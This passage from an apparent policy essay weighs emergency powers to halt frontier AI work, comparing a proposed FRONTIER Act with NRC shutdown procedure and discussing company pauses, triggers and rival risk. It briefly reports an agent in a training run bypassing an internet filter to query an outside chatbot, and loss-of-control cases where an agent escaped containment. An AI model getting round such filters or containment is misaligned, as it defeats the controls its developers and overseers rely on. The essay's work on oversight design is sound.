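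Inspectors need surprise less for logs than for valves, as long as the company has to preserve the logs. Waiting a day for a warrant would do little harm if nobody could delete the logs in the meantime.

### Contesting an order

A company should be able to challenge a finding, but an emergency power would be useless if a challenge automatically suspended the order. The FRONTIER Act handles this much as the NRC does. Its orders take effect as soon as the company receives them, and the company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, the same test as in the NRC's rule.

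The Secretary would normally have to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, and could skip this step only by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it.

The protection is weaker than it looks because the Secretary can choose who runs the hearing, and courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days before any judge considered the evidence. The Secretary is also a political appointee and can overrule the bill's own AI official. An independent panel that heard these cases within a week would protect companies better without weakening the power.

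The bill does limit political pressure in another way. Its procedure would be the only means for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could not use export controls for that purpose, for example.

In Europe, a company can normally respond before the Commission imposes a measure, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

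### What the 2026 pauses covered

OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown that a halt doesn't have to close a company. After the July attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

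OpenAI's next pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools.

A regulator could copy these boundaries by issuing orders that cover one training run, one type of training environment, or any use of a model with tools. The last kind of order is important because a company that stops training a dangerous model may still have thousands of copies working internally. A company that stops a training run can save the model and continue later, though idle computers and lost time are expensive.

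The companies decided when to stop, what to include and when it was safe to start again. In September OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and nobody outside the company had to agree. A plant shut under the NRC's special process, by contrast, can't restart without the agency's written permission. OpenAI may have used equally strict criteria, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it restarted because it had met them or because it was falling behind.

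### Can fixed triggers keep up?

A trigger based on a particular model can be out of date within weeks. One based on a fixed amount of computing power can also become outdated if later models need less to become dangerous. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it, so covering dangerous models trained with fewer operations would require a new law.

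Triggers based on a loss of control should last longer, because "an agent took over a system that was supposed to contain it" means much the same for next year's model as for this year's. The regulator would still have to revise its tests and examples often, but it wouldn't need a new table for every release.

The procedure also has to be fast enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who decides that an earlier favourable assessment no longer holds has seven days to report it. The company then has a week to reply, and the verifier another week to give an opinion on the reply. OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover of Artifactory only six days before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the attack could have started before the first report was due. The bill's faster route, a referral to the Secretary within 72 hours, applies only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. An automatic hold on the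 affected activity would close this gap without giving anyone the power to shut down the company.

Companies could also avoid an order by renaming or retraining the model. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by extending orders to modified versions and to new models trained in substantial part on the old model's outputs. That rule could cover many models, because developers often use one model to help train the next. An order should therefore specify which successors it covers and what evidence would release them from it.

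### Would the risk move to a rival?

When one reactor shuts down, other power stations make up the electricity, which rarely makes any of them much more dangerous. Halting one AI company could have worse side effects. Its customers might move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, and that competitor might rush to take advantage of the halt. An American order also wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

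Whether the risk moves to another company depends on what regulators halt. If they withdraw a popular model, customers will want a replacement within hours. But if they stop a badly contained cybersecurity test, nobody else has to run it, and the danger from that test ends. Most of the 2026 pauses were of this second kind, which is a good reason to start with narrow orders on internal work.

A long halt to training is the hardest case because it would give rivals a lead, and a company that expected this would have a strong reason to hide the problem. The NRC's practice of checking other plants for a fault found at one offers a partial answer. After an order against one developer, the regulator could require all the others to check for the same weakness within days, and require any that couldn't show their containment worked to pause the same activity. Rivals would then gain less from having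 been lucky or having looked less carefully. The regulator couldn't impose these requirements on laboratories abroad, so a government considering a long halt would still have to weigh the risk it would remove at home against the risk it might add elsewhere.
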